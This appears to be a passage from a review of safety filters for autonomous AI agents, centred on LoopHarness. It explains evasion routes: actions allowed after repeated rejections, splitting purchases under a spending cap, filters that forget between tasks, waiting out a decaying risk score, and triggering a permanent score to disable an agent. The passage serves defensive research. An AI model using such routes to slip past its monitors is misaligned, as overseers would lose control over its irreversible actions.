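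A retry limit gives little protection if the action goes ahead once the limit is reached. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, the system accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections so that the episode could continue. This happened in 28 episodes, and the verifier had given the same reason all three times. The team reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking proposals, but this figure counts each rejection separately, so an action that eventually went ahead could count as three interceptions.

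### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Harm can build up even when the filter classifies each action correctly. If a filter allows any purchase under $100, an agent can spend $90 in each of 20 rounds, for a total of $1,800. Repeating a permitted action can also be harmful, for example when an agent gets no reply to a payment and sends it again. LeanGuard prevents this by recording approved calls before they run and blocking a second attempt at a one-time action while the result of the first is unknown.

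Wu and colleagues studied agents that start from one human goal and then repeatedly find work in places such as issue trackers, do it, and save notes for the next round. But most filters discard their record of suspicious events when a new task starts. Monitors of tool-call sequences have the same problem if they examine each run separately.

Sometimes a filter receives none of the evidence that an action is harmful. Suppose a user has rejected a task, and the agent later proposes it again and cites an approval. The approval counts only if the user gave it after the rejection, so a filter that doesn't receive the two dates cannot tell whether it counts. Wu and colleagues proved that if everything a filter reads over a whole episode is equally likely in a harmful case and a matching harmless one, its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To catch 90% of the harmful episodes, it would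 have to flag 90% of the harmless ones. Making the filter more capable, or only having it remember the same information for longer, would not help. The filter needs additional evidence, such as the dates.

Their system, LoopHarness, keeps such evidence across rounds. It records rejected tasks and approvals, checks the agent's saved notes for tampering, and stops the agent after a set number of suspicious irreversible actions. It also keeps a risk score:

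risk now = max(new risk, γ · previous risk)

If γ is less than 1, earlier suspicions count for less each round, so an attacker can get past the filter by waiting. Suppose γ is 0.7 and the filter blocks a sensitive task while the score is at least 0.5. A score of 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one quiet round and to 0.39 after two, so the filter then allows the task. LoopHarness permanently sets γ to 1 once a written rule detects a definite violation, such as a forged source. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against three versions of the score, with 200 attacks for each result.

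| Quiet rounds before the attack | Score resets every round | Score fades | Score is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

Wu and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage that doesn't depend on the number of rounds:

expected unauthorised irreversible actions ≤ *B* + *m* − 1 + *m*/δ

The system halts at *B* suspicious actions, and at most *m* irreversible actions can run in one round. δ is the minimum probability that a language model catches a round containing an unauthorised action that breaks no written rule. With *B* = 3, *m* = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 8 actions. If δ were 0.01, the limit would be 204. The theorem assumes a value for δ, and the team's tests with adaptive attacks do not establish one.

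In 1,000 test episodes, LoopHarness cut the attack success rate from 97.6% with an ordinary filter to 0.1%, while the agent completed almost as many legitimate tasks (96.9% compared with 97.3%). But each of the five kinds of attack violated a requirement that one of LoopHarness's components checks. When the team removed a component, at least 96% of the corresponding attacks succeeded. These results are good evidence that the components work as designed, but weak evidence about attacks that the designers did not anticipate.

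The permanent score also gives an attacker a way to disable the agent. LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the score, and when the attacker's only aim was to trigger it, the agent did not complete its full set of tasks in any episode. Wu and colleagues recommend adding a secure way for authorised people to clear the score. They warn that the safety mechanism causes outages if nobody is available to respond when the system halts.
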